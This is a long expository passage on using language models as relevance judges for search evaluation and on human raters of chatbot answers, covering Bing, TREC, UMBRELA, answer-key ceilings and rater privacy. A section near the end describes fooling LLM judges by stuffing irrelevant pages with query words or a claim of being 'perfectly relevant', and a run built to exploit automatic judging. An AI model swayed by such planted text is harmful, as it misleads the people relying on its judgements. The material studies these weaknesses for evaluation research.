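The basic prompt contained the query, the document and instructions adapted from TREC's. The researchers switched each of five additions on or off, which gave 32 possible prompts.

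| Addition to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
|---|---|
| Score the page's match to the searcher's intent and its trustworthiness before giving an overall score | +0.21 |
| Include TREC's note on which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Include TREC's short description of the need | +0.01 |
| Tell the model that it is a search quality rater | −0.04 |
| Ask for the scores of five imaginary raters | −0.13 |

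Kappa ranged from 0.20 for the worst prompt to 0.64 for the best, which combined the first three additions. Two groups of trained assessors had reached 0.52 on TREC documents, so the model could look much worse or somewhat better than a trained person, depending on its prompt. The researchers had expected the last two additions to help. They suspected that asking for separate aspects worked mainly because it made the model work in steps, since the prompt never defined trustworthiness or explained how to weigh it.

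They then rewrote the best prompt in 42 ways without changing its meaning, and kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One version that reached 0.72 replaced the formal definitions of the grades with "0 = no match, 1 = some match, 2 = great match". A reader could not have predicted from the wording that it would do better than the original.

This instability makes gold labels more necessary. A sensible prompt might produce a judge that scores 0.50 or one that scores 0.72, and the labels would look equally plausible. A fairly small set of trusted labels is enough to tell the difference. The researchers split their 3,000 documents in half 1,000 times, each time choosing the best paraphrase on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt in 989 of the trials. The choice has to be repeated for every new model, because a prompt that suits one may not suit the next.

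The sample also made the labels look better than they would in ordinary use. Two thirds of its documents were relevant, compared with about 6% of the judged documents in the full collection. The published results imply that GPT-4, with the best prompt, missed about 21% of the relevant documents and accepted about 10% of the irrelevant ones. If those error rates held for the full collection, GPT-4 would accept about twice as many irrelevant documents as relevant ones, and kappa would fall to roughly 0.4. When the researchers had GPT-4 label the documents that 110 search systems had returned, Kendall's tau between the resulting rankings of those systems and TREC's was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the scoring formula. Voorhees had obtained 0.94 by replacing one human assessor with another, although on different data.

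### Later models and inflated scores

GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies do not suggest that better models have solved the problem. Most of these studies use TREC collections from 2019 onwards, which contain short web passages graded from 0 to 3, so their kappas are not directly comparable with those from TREC-Robust. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested eight models on up to 3,498 query-passage pairs. With neutrally worded prompts, kappa ranged from 0.33 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.50 for Claude Opus 4.8.

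Part of the explanation is that the assessors' labels are one opinion among several. In *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a prompt modelled on Bing's and got a kappa of 0.52 on the 2019 collection, with the grades reduced to relevant or not relevant. The search researchers who re-judged that collection for Parry and colleagues reached only about 0.3, although the two studies may have drawn the line between the grades differently. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.40 on a 2024 collection, which TREC released after the model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised the labels. The drop may reflect memorisation of the older collections, or the newer material may be harder to judge.

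The models' errors in these studies tend to be on the lenient side. In the 2024 collection, Mohtadi and colleagues found that GPT-4o labelled 21% of passages not relevant, while human assessors gave 37% that label. Seven of the eight models that Zhang and Li tested were more lenient than the assessors. The eighth was a reasoning model, which they reported separately. Small models can be far worse. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the assessors had, and only 5% to 12% lower. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top grade, but often counted it as somewhat relevant.

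A lenient judge can hide the difference between a good search engine and a mediocre one. If it gives partial credit to most of what both return, their scores move closer together, and testing more queries will not correct this.

Yu and colleagues found that sending people only the cases where a model is unsure would not work with their four models. On yes-or-no labels, each model assigned an average probability of more than 95% to its own answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Asking the models to compare two passages was more promising. When the researchers showed them each pair in both orders, the models gave inconsistent answers on 24% to 45% of pairs. But when a model chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the assessors in 85% to 93% of cases.

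Prompts still matter, though large models have become less sensitive to them. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) collected prompts from published search researchers and from language models, and tested 72 of them on three models. GPT-4o's graded labels were fairly stable across prompts, while those of two small models varied widely. No single prompt was always best, but an open copy of Bing's was among the strongest for graded labels. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect that it did well because it divides relevance into aspects. That would fit the gain of 0.21 in Microsoft's experiment.

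Zhang and Li kept the instructions fixed and varied only the tone of the text around them, using three wordings at each of five levels from rude to deferential. Tone hardly affected most models. One deferential wording cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but two equally polite wordings caused no such drop. DeepSeek V4 Flash's kappa rose by about 0.05 at both extremes of tone, apparently because it graded more strictly, which brought its grades closer to the assessors' average. A judge's kappa can therefore rise because it has become stricter, without it being any better at telling good passages from bad ones.

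### Right labels for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach the right label by relying on the wrong part of a document. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, tested for this with a collection of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every relevant passage. They first asked three models whether whole articles were relevant. Llama 3.1, a small open model, accepted at least 90% of the relevant articles, but also about 70% of the irrelevant ones that search systems had ranked highly. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini rejected most of the irrelevant articles, but also 28% to 43% of the relevant ones.

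The researchers then gave Llama and GPT-4.1 mini only articles that people had found relevant, and asked the models to extract the useful text. Between 53% and 62% of the text GPT-4.1 mini selected fell within the human highlights, depending on the collection and the examples in the prompt. Llama often selected more than half of the article, so it was likely to include the right passage without identifying it. It was least precise on long articles with only a short relevant passage. Document-level labels would have hidden these failures, because every article was correctly labelled "relevant".

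Evaluators also cannot correct for leniency by subtracting a standard amount, because the two GPT models were too strict. GPT-4 was also stricter than the assessors on TREC-Robust, labelling 44% of the sample not relevant when the true share was a third. The direction of the error varies with the model, the prompt and the material, so evaluators need to check each combination against human labels.

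### Brazilian legal texts

Most of these tests used English text on general subjects. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a harder test from 14,469 regulations and other official acts of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors, who had helped curate the documents, independently graded up to 812 pairs of queries and documents as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. The researchers then gave the same pairs to DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model, using two prompts for each model.

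Weighted kappa, which penalises a two-grade disagreement more than a one-grade disagreement, was 0.55 to 0.73 between the auditors and 0.32 to 0.53 between the models and individual auditors. Some queries were ambiguous. One asked for the "rules of procedure", which could mean those of the court or those of its training institute, and it was unclear how to grade later amendments.

Ambiguity can't explain all the models' errors, though. All the auditors who judged them agreed that 360 of the pairs were irrelevant. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave that label to about 77% of them, but GPT-5 mini did so for only 51% to 53%. GPT-5 mini was better at recognising relevant legal documents, agreeing with the auditors on about 85% of the 66 pairs they unanimously called relevant. The model built for Brazilian Portuguese had no clear advantage.

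Whether such labels are usable depends on what evaluators do with them. The researchers ranked 15 search systems with the models' labels and with the auditors' combined labels. Tau was between 0.81 and 0.94 for scoring formulas that took account of the order of the results, and between 0.77 and 0.87 for formulas that only counted relevant documents in the top ten. Queries averaged only about 6.5 relevant documents each, so a few wrongly accepted ones could change a system's count considerably. On the order-sensitive formulas, two of the four expert auditors individually reproduced the combined ranking less well than any of the models did, possibly because they had left more documents unjudged.

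Even an expert's approval can be weak evidence if the expert sees the machine's answer first. For *JurisTCU* (2025), a collection of decisions by the same court, Fernandes and colleagues had a language model grade 15 documents per query and then asked a domain expert to correct the grades. They report that the expert fully agreed with the model, but warn that people who check existing labels tend to accept them unless the error is obvious.

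Labelling with a language model complicates later tests of other models. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (Fernandes and Pereira, 2026) evaluated Jev, a cheap model that chooses from fixed options without writing text. Jev's agreement with the *JurisTCU* labels, which a language model helped produce, was 0.82 as measured by kappa. Its agreement with labels from experts alone was 0.52 on the court's regulations and 0.65 on legislative proposals. The collections differ in other ways, but the 0.82 may partly reflect the similarity between Jev and the model that helped label *JurisTCU*.

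### What people do now

At Bing, trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's recent output every week, covering different kinds of result. A team that knows both the crowd and the model investigates any change in how often, or in what way, people and the model disagree. Thomas and colleagues report that large changes are rare and that the team sides with the model about as often as with the assessors. Bing also has the model regularly relabel a fixed set of queries. Those labels should stay the same, so a change quickly exposes a fault in the system.

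People used to produce most of the labels, and now they supply the standard and audit the results. Searchers say what they wanted, assessors look for drift, and metrics specialists decide who was right when the two sources disagree. This work now takes fewer judgements, but each one affects far more of the output. A mistake in the gold set can lead Microsoft to choose a prompt that spoils millions of labels, whereas a careless crowd worker might spoil a few hundred.

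A few human labels can also help directly. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that small models, each trained on human labels for one topic, agreed with assessors more closely than general LLM judges did. Those classifiers needed at least 64 labels per topic. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used only 16, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write three short grading programs for each topic. If a searcher wants to know when the Salvation Army began, for example, a program checks whether each passage is about the right subject, whether it gives the date, and how closely it keeps to the question.

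These programs, written with 16 human labels per topic as a guide, agreed with NIST's assessors more than classifiers trained on the same labels did, on all seven collections tested. At TREC's old pace of two judgements a minute, 16 labels would take eight minutes, but finding suitable examples would add to that. The researchers picked examples of every grade from existing labels, and an assessor starting without labels would have to read more documents to find them.

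Auditors also have to decide how much agreement to expect. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with three people who judged whether captions matched images. The model's kappa with each person was 0.57 to 0.61, slightly below the 0.64 to 0.68 between people. The study warns against measuring agreement with the majority vote instead, because that overstates how well a model agrees with any one person.

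As models improved, Microsoft found that its gold sets no longer separated good prompts from better ones, and it had to build harder sets that recorded finer distinctions. Once the model was more accurate than outside labellers, only the searchers themselves could settle difficult cases. Searchers are reliable about what they were looking for, but Thomas and colleagues concede that a distracting caption or an unreliable page can still sway them. A patient, for example, can say which page about a drug was more useful without knowing whether its dosage advice is safe. Microsoft's model did not replace Bing's safety systems, and topics such as health and finance still needed editorial input.

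## Can a language model write the answer key?

Microsoft could check its labelling model against its own searchers' judgements, but most academic researchers have no searchers to ask. They compare systems on shared test collections instead. Other groups may reuse a collection's answer key for decades, so a flaw in the key can distort many published results. Since 2023, search researchers have disagreed about whether a language model can write such a key without human assessors.

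Faggioli and colleagues set out the arguments for and against in 2023 and ran an early test in which GPT-3.5 re-judged the 10,828 passages that assessors had labelled for a 2021 TREC task. The model's labels cost about a cent each, compared with 25 cents for human labels in a similar project. Kappa between the model and the assessors was only 0.26 on whether passages were relevant, but the same system ranked first under both sets of labels. The model's labels were slightly worse for telling systems apart, with statistical tests detecting a difference between 69% of pairs of systems, compared with 74% under the assessors' labels.

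Despite the savings, Faggioli and colleagues advised against removing people. A search engine exists to help people, and a model's judgments of relevance might differ systematically from theirs in ways that are hard to detect. They also warned that the evaluation becomes circular if a search system uses the same model that writes the key. The key will then agree with the system's predictions, and the system could get a nearly perfect score even if its results are not that good.

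### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Microsoft had described Bing's labeller but had not released any software. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presents an open-source reproduction, which TREC adopted that year for a track on retrieval-augmented generation. Systems in this track find passages and then have a language model write an answer from them. The dispute concerns the first step.

Research groups submitted 75 ranked lists, or runs, for a set of 301 queries. Upadhyay and co-authors compared rankings of these runs under UMBRELA's labels and under human assessors' labels, and tau was 0.89, about what Voorhees had obtained by exchanging one human assessor for another. The rankings came no closer to the fully manual ones when UMBRELA filtered the passages before people judged them, or when people corrected UMBRELA's labels. The group concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully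 manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". Soboroff was one of the co-authors, although he published his case against machine-written keys in the same year.

The queries were new, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Much of the agreement still came from averaging over queries, as it does with human assessors. Fernandes and Pereira note that agreement was weaker when the group compared systems on individual topics.

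### Disagreement at the top

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion. They pointed out that Faggioli and colleagues had already found a tau of 0.86 and still advised keeping human assessors. They also argued that the new figure was inflated, because some of the 75 runs were so poor that any reasonable key would put them at the bottom. Researchers who publish a new method usually have to show that it beats the best existing systems, so the order at the top matters most to them. Among the top 20 runs, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the order of roughly one pair in four. UMBRELA's top-ranked run came fifth under human labels.

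Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because assessors judged only 27 of the queries and the best runs had similar scores. If changing the assessor typically shifts the gap between two systems by 0.10 on a single query, it shifts the average over 27 queries by about 0.02. Two runs that are 0.02 apart would then swap places about one time in seven, even if both assessors were human. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge the small sample, but they give no tau between two sets of human labels for the same 20 runs. With a tau of 0.51, the study did not establish agreement at the top, but without that human comparison it is unclear whether a second group of people would have agreed more.

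A run that Clarke's own team designed to exploit automatic judging is harder to explain as noise. The team collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs to rank them. The run came 5th under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under the assessors'. The team used a prompt that Faggioli and colleagues had published, not UMBRELA's own, so keeping a judge's exact instructions secret would not have prevented this.

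Developers can produce the same effect without trying to cheat. Clarke and Dietz simulated every team using UMBRELA's labels to re-rank its results, with the highest-graded passages first. The re-ranked results also scored better under human labels, so a developer would have a good reason to do this. But UMBRELA's labels then became much less useful for comparing the teams' results.

| Runs compared | Tau with human ranking, as submitted | Tau with human ranking, after re-ranking |
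|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

Five runs make only ten pairs, so the last figure means the two keys ordered seven of them differently. Ten pairs are too few to prove much by themselves, but the scores are more striking. Clarke and Dietz used NDCG, which compares a ranking with the best possible one and has a maximum of 1. Twelve of the re-ranked runs scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the assessors'.

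After re-ranking, every run lists the passages with UMBRELA's top grade first. If an assessor thinks that half of those passages are poor, their order matters a good deal. UMBRELA's key gives them all the same credit, so it can't be used to detect the mistakes that remain.

### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff makes a more general argument, which would apply even if no developer used the judge in a search system. It can be laid out in four steps:

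1. A search system predicts which documents are relevant.
2. An assessor also makes a prediction. TREC's assessors say which documents they would use in a report, but they never write the report.
3. An evaluation compares these two sets of predictions and declares one of them to be the truth. One could equally well treat the system's output as the key and score the assessor against it.
4. A ranking made by copying the key gets a perfect score, so no system can score higher than its key.

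A system that is better than its answer key must differ from the key somewhere, and it loses points wherever it does. If a language model wrote the key, a system better than the model will score worse than it. Soboroff concludes that such a key can only measure systems worse than the best models available when it was made. He also asks why anyone who trusted a model to judge relevance would not simply use it as the search engine.

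When a model writes the answer key, a system more accurate than the model can score lower than a copy of it. Suppose each document is either relevant or not, and the model's key labels 90% of them correctly. A perfect system agrees with the key only when the key is right, so it scores 90. A system that is right 95% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the key, agrees with the key when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it scores 86. A copy of the model scores 100, although it is right only 90% of the time.

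The perfect system still scores higher than the 95% system, even though both are more accurate than the key. With independent errors, a system's score is 10 points plus 0.8 times its accuracy, so a more accurate system always scores higher. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 4, which makes it somewhat harder to detect. Soboroff is right that nothing can score above the key, but a flawed key can still correctly rank systems more accurate than itself.

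The order breaks down when a system makes the same mistakes as the key. Since there are only two labels, a system and a key that are both wrong about a document agree with each other. The general formula is:

score = 1 − (system's error rate) − (key's error rate) + 2 × (share of documents that both get wrong)

| System | Accuracy | Errors it shares with the key | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect system | 100% | none | 90 |
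| Strong system | 95% | only by chance | 86 |
| Ordinary system | 90% | only by chance | 82 |
| Ordinary system | 90% | half | 90 |
| Copy of the judge | 90% | all | 100 |

A system that is right 90% of the time scores higher than the 95% system once it shares more than 30% of its errors with the key. If it shares half, it ties with the perfect system. Real keys are messier, because relevant documents are rare and a model may accept bad ones more often than it rejects good ones. But the example suggests that evaluators should worry more about shared errors than about the ceiling. A search system built with the judge, or with a similar model, is likely to share many of the judge's errors.

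### Replies to the argument

Human keys also limit how good a system can be shown to be, as Soboroff accepts, because a system that corrected an assessor's mistakes would lose points. Parry and colleagues estimated this limit for the 2019 collection that they re-judged. They turned the new assessors' labels into rankings and scored them against the original key, as they would a search engine's results. The best of these rankings reached an NDCG of 0.81. Leading systems built on language models already score between 0.78 and 0.80, and Parry and colleagues suggest that anything above 0.81 may reflect a fit to the original assessors' opinions.

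An answer key written by human assessors can also become less reliable over time, because search systems gradually pick up the assessors' quirks as developers train and tune on the published labels. If a language model writes the key, many of the systems may share its quirks from the start, because their developers used the same model or a related one.

It also matters whether the judge has information that the systems being tested lack, and Soboroff makes an exception for judges that do. In 2007, Büttcher and colleagues, including Soboroff, trained a classifier on the human labels for each topic and used it to label documents that nobody had judged. The systems being tested did not have access to the human labels, so the classifier had an advantage. The grading programs that Agichtein and colleagues wrote with 16 human labels per topic have the same kind of advantage.

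Faggioli and colleagues considered two advantages a judge might have over the search system it grades, and found weaknesses in both. The judge could need too much computing power to run inside a search engine, but a developer can still run it on the top few results, as Clarke's team did. The judge could also have extra facts about what counts as a good answer. But if people have to supply those facts, people are still essential, and if a program can collect them, a search system probably could too.

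Even facts that people write and keep secret may not help, because a language model may be able to guess them, as Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. If the hidden criteria for a question about a drug are its dose, side effects and interactions, any good model will cover these without seeing the list. Dietz and colleagues propose testing this directly by asking a model to predict the secret criteria and checking whether its guesses produce the same ranking of systems.

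Labels from real searchers are a better solution, and Microsoft used them to choose Bing's labeller. In the example, scoring against the searcher's own labels lowers the copy of the judge from 100 to 90 and raises the perfect system from 90 to 100. The top score then goes to the system that agrees with the searcher, as it should. A modest sample of these labels may be enough to expose a judge's errors or correct its scores. The sample has to include results from current systems, because a judge that passed a test on older ones may still fail on systems that use a model like it.

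### Higher scores for systems built on language models

Clarke and Dietz's simulation used an exact copy of the judge. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether a looser relationship to the judge has a similar effect. For the queries in two TREC collections, from 2019 and 2020, they took the top 100 passages from a keyword search and re-ranked them. Some rankings came from language models, and others from the assessors' own labels, either in the ideal order or with deliberate mistakes, such as swapping the best passage with the worst. Four versions of Google's Gemini then served as judges. The smallest agreed with the assessors about as often as expected by chance, with a kappa near zero.

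These are some of the NDCG scores for the 2019 queries:

| Ranking | Under human labels | Under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Lowest-scoring language-model ranker | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Highest-scoring language-model ranker | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Order of the assessors' labels | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Same order, with best and worst exchanged | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The two rankings made from the assessors' labels beat every language-model ranker when scored with human labels, but lost to all of them when scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. The result was the same for the 2020 queries. Most of the rankers used older Google models from outside the Gemini family, so the result was not simply due to Gemini giving high scores to rankers built on the same model. Reserving one model for judging, which Dietz and colleagues suggest as a partial remedy, may therefore not be enough.

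The experiment probably exaggerates the bias. A ranking made from the assessors' labels copies the human key, just as Clarke and Dietz's re-ranked runs copied UMBRELA's, so it was bound to come first under human labels. Other people would also have scored it lower, judging by the 0.81 that Parry and colleagues obtained for their new assessors. A fairer test would score both kinds of ranking against fresh human labels. Still, anyone relying on Gemini would have judged the assessors' preferred results worse than those of every language-model ranker, a serious mistake if the assessors represent the users.

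The judges also had trouble with small differences. Balog and colleagues made six rankings from the assessors' labels and degraded them by different amounts. Under human labels, all the differences between the rankings were statistically significant. The three usable judges put 3 of the 15 pairs in the wrong order for 2019 and 1 of the 15 for 2020. In a comparison of two language-model rankers, Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels showed no significant difference where human labels showed a very clear one.

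When Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, Gemini 1.5 Pro, acting as the judge, graded the new versions slightly lower than the originals, if anything. They tested only one writing model and one judge, on short passages. Other researchers have found that models give higher scores to text written by models from their own family, especially when they grade longer writing such as summaries. For search results, the more pressing problem seems to be that the ranker and the judge make similar mistakes about which passages answer the question.

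### Documents that fool the judge

Web publishers can exploit the mistakes language models make when judging relevance. Balog and colleagues describe experiments by Marwah Alaofi and others, who inserted the words of a query at random positions in irrelevant passages. Most of the language models they tested became more likely to call these passages relevant. Soboroff notes that ordinary passages the models wrongly called relevant also often contained words from the query. The title of Alaofi's paper includes another trick, a statement in the document that it is "perfectly relevant".

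A human assessor would immediately spot a page that a publisher had stuffed with random keywords. If a search engine and its judge both rely on language models, the engine may rank the page near the top and the judge may rate it relevant, so the evaluation would record a false improvement. The publisher would have deliberately caused the kind of shared error described in the earlier example.

Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, try to make such errors easier to find by dividing the judgement into parts. The model separately grades how precisely a passage answers the query, whether it covers the whole subject and not just one word of it, how much of it concerns the query, and whether it gives useful background. A final prompt combines the four grades. With a small open model, this method ranked systems about as well as other strong methods did. A person can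 also see why a passage passed, but only by checking the separate grades.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some people on different sides had agreed on conditions for using machine labels. Dietz's eight co-authors include Clarke and Nick Craswell of Microsoft. Craswell worked on both Bing's labeller and UMBRELA. The nine would accept machine labels in a research paper if someone has recently checked the judge against real users' judgements, and if the researchers also report other measures and can show that the judge has not influenced the systems under test. They also want researchers to measure the judge's known biases and correct for them.

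One of their precautions is to test the people who check a model's labels by including some deliberately wrong labels and seeing whether the checkers notice. They also recommend reporting agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings, because rankings can match even when many of the labels differ.

Balog and colleagues would use language models to pick out promising systems, which people then evaluate. They advise against using a model only to fill gaps in an answer key written by people. A new system tends to find documents that no assessor has seen, so it would get more of its labels from the model, and models are often more lenient than people. The new system could then score higher just because a model graded more of its results.

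The design company Canva avoids predicting relevance altogether. Dietz and colleagues describe how it has a language model invent a document, similar documents to act as decoys, and a query from someone trying to find the first document again. The right answer is known from the start because the model wrote the query to fit it. The invented searches may not resemble real ones, so Canva bases them on statistics about its users and later tests promising changes on live traffic. The method works only when there is one right document to find.

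Researchers who build new collections have begun to separate the model that ranks from the model that judges. *A Sensitivity-Aware Test Collection for Search Among Personal Information* (2026) covers about 129,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 150 queries. Its creators collected three crowd workers' judgements for each pair of query and email in their pools, then added labels from a language model. They also tested a ranker based on the same model as their judge and report that it did not come first. This is only weak reassurance, since the ranker may still have placed higher than it deserved.

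TREC itself still uses human assessors. In the 2025 edition of the track where UMBRELA became known, people graded the relevance of documents from 0 to 4, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). Organisers of other tracks do use language models when manual judging is too expensive. *TREC Auto Judge*, a proposal for a new track, criticises the fact that each track picks its judge ad hoc, which risks inconsistent results and hidden biases.

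Their track, AutoJudge, began in 2026 and follows a suggestion by Dietz and colleagues for a yearly contest between judges. Participants receive anonymised runs from two other TREC tracks before anyone has assessed them, and have their judges score each system. When the official manual assessments arrive, TREC ranks the judges by comparing their scores with those assessments, as its *Call for Participation* explains. The organisers also want to learn how each kind of judge can fail and which precautions help. Because the runs are new each year, each contest tests judges on current systems, including any that use language models to rank results, and TREC needs new human labels every time.

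## Raters for chatbots: from crowd workers to paid specialists

Search researchers can reuse a relevance judgement for any later system that returns the same document. But a chatbot writes a new text each time, so nobody can label its answers in advance. Evaluators can reuse their questions, but a person or a program has to judge every new model's answers.

Written answers are also harder to mark as right or wrong. A person who asks for help with a resignation letter might be equally happy with three sentences or a full page, so there is no single correct answer. Developers therefore often show a rater two or more answers to the same request and ask which is best. This resembles Google's side-by-side test, except that each answer is one continuous text, usually with no human author to look up.

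Raters can miss a mistake in a well-written answer. Suppose a man asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back while he is on tablets for high blood pressure. One answer is friendly and neatly arranged, and tells him that a normal dose is fine. The other is clumsy but asks which tablets he takes, because ibuprofen combined with some of them can damage the kidneys. A pharmacist would prefer the second answer, but a rater with no medical training might well choose the first.

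### From InstructGPT to Project Lily

In 2022, OpenAI used comparisons of this kind to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote model answers to some prompts and ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to others, giving up to 36 pairs to compare per prompt. OpenAI then trained a second model to predict which answers the contractors would prefer, and adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly. Two contractors agreed on the better answer about 73% of the time. Because their ratings were used to train the model as well as measure it, the model learned to do more of whatever the contractors liked, for good reasons or bad.

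By 2026 this work employed far more people. Using leaked documents, Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, described a project in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between ChatGPT and its users. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and works through three stages:

1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to want.
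3. Rate and critique several replies that ChatGPT has generated.

The second stage presumably keeps the replies from influencing how raters interpret the question. Google's search raters likewise work out what a query means before they grade results. OpenAI tells Lily's contractors that an excellent reply grasps the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". The contractors also steer ChatGPT away from flattery and from presenting itself as human. Their written critiques give OpenAI the rater's reasons, which a relevance label does not.

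Lily is one of several projects. A week later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that, according to an internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. That is the same order of magnitude as Google's 16,000 search raters in 2023. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

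### Strangers reading private conversations

Search raters mostly grade public web pages, while Lily's contractors read what people typed to ChatGPT, which many use as a therapist or confidant. The dashboard hides the username, but the prompts can still contain personal details. Some prompts come with a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and sometimes where they live. Cox saw prompts in which users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. Someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagined a contractor reading them.

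OpenAI responded that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information. The company acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous references, and can also remove too much. Contractors have instructions to escalate any task where they find personal information. Users can also opt out of having their conversations used for training, but this only helps people who know that the setting exists and what it covers.

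A better filter would solve only part of the problem, because raters often need the private details. Whether "you should leave your job" is good advice depends on the person's savings, health and family. If OpenAI removes those facts, the rater can judge the reply's tone but has little basis for judging the advice. If it leaves them in, a colleague or neighbour might recognise the person even without a name.

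Meta faced the same complaint a year earlier. In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) writes that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot reported seeing phone numbers and email addresses, and two said they had seen selfies. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information contractors see and gives them rules for handling it, but that those working on personalising the AI may see some personal information. That exception makes sense, since nobody can judge whether a reply suits a particular user without knowing something about the user.

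### Specialist questions and lay raters

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, employed contractors to rate Google's Gemini. In its guidelines, it used to tell them to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a rater with no scientific background, who could skip a niche question about cardiology.

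In December 2024, Google reversed the rule. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, citing TechCrunch, the new guidelines read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters were to assess the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content they had not signed a consent form to evaluate. One contractor objected that skipping had seemed intended "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better".

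Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content. It said their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson said the new wording would not necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were being asked only about what they understood.

This is a reasonable defence if Google grades style and content separately. A lay rater can tell that an answer about a heart drug ignores half the question or gives the dose only in the ninth paragraph. But if the rater gives one overall grade, or picks one of two answers, style and content are combined. The rater's note about missing knowledge then matters, because Google could use it to discount the grade or send the answer to a physician. The published extracts from the guidelines do not show what Google did with the note. If lay raters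 share a bias, as the "bronze" judges in the study by Bailey and colleagues seem to have done, averaging their grades will not remove it.

Google was also paying for more knowledgeable raters by then. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour and its "super raters", who included teachers, writers and people with advanced degrees, at $21. The $5 difference is small for the extra expertise it is meant to buy. An advanced degree in one field, such as physics, also doesn't help a rater judge answers in another, such as advice about chemotherapy.

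### Recruiting and checking professionals

Mercor is one of several companies that now supply AI developers with people who have worked in the relevant field. Applicants typically submit a CV and take a video interview with an AI interviewer, and Mercor matches those it accepts to projects. Two of the contractors who spoke to Cox about their work on OpenAI's models were hired this way. Mercor said it recruits contractors for their "expertise and judgement".

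OpenAI has published a fuller account of how it recruited and checked experts for *GDPval*, its own test of professional work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a record of promotion, recognition and management; on average, they had 14 years of experience. Applicants also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and OpenAI chose fewer than one in ten to write tasks.

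OpenAI then checked the tasks the experts had written. A language model screened each one for obvious problems, such as missing files or work that seemed to need only five minutes, but the experts could ignore the problems it flagged. A generalist confirmed that the task followed the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation judged whether it was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the information supplied. A third expert then worked with the author until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews and five on average. OpenAI promoted the best task writers to reviewers, and the best reviewers to lead reviewers.

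These checks are much stronger than a quiz on a rating manual, but they are expensive. At the median US wages that Patwardhan and colleagues used, an hour of reviewing cost about $47, more than twice a super rater's starting pay. They note that people this experienced probably earn more.

Developers also want specialists for the examples they can supply. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*, OpenAI and the firm Handshake AI asked contractors for actual documents, spreadsheets and other files from previous jobs. Contractors were supposed to remove confidential and personal information before uploading the files, and had a ChatGPT tool to help. This practice moves the privacy risk from chatbot users to former employers and their clients, and relies on each contractor to recognise what is confidential.

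### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

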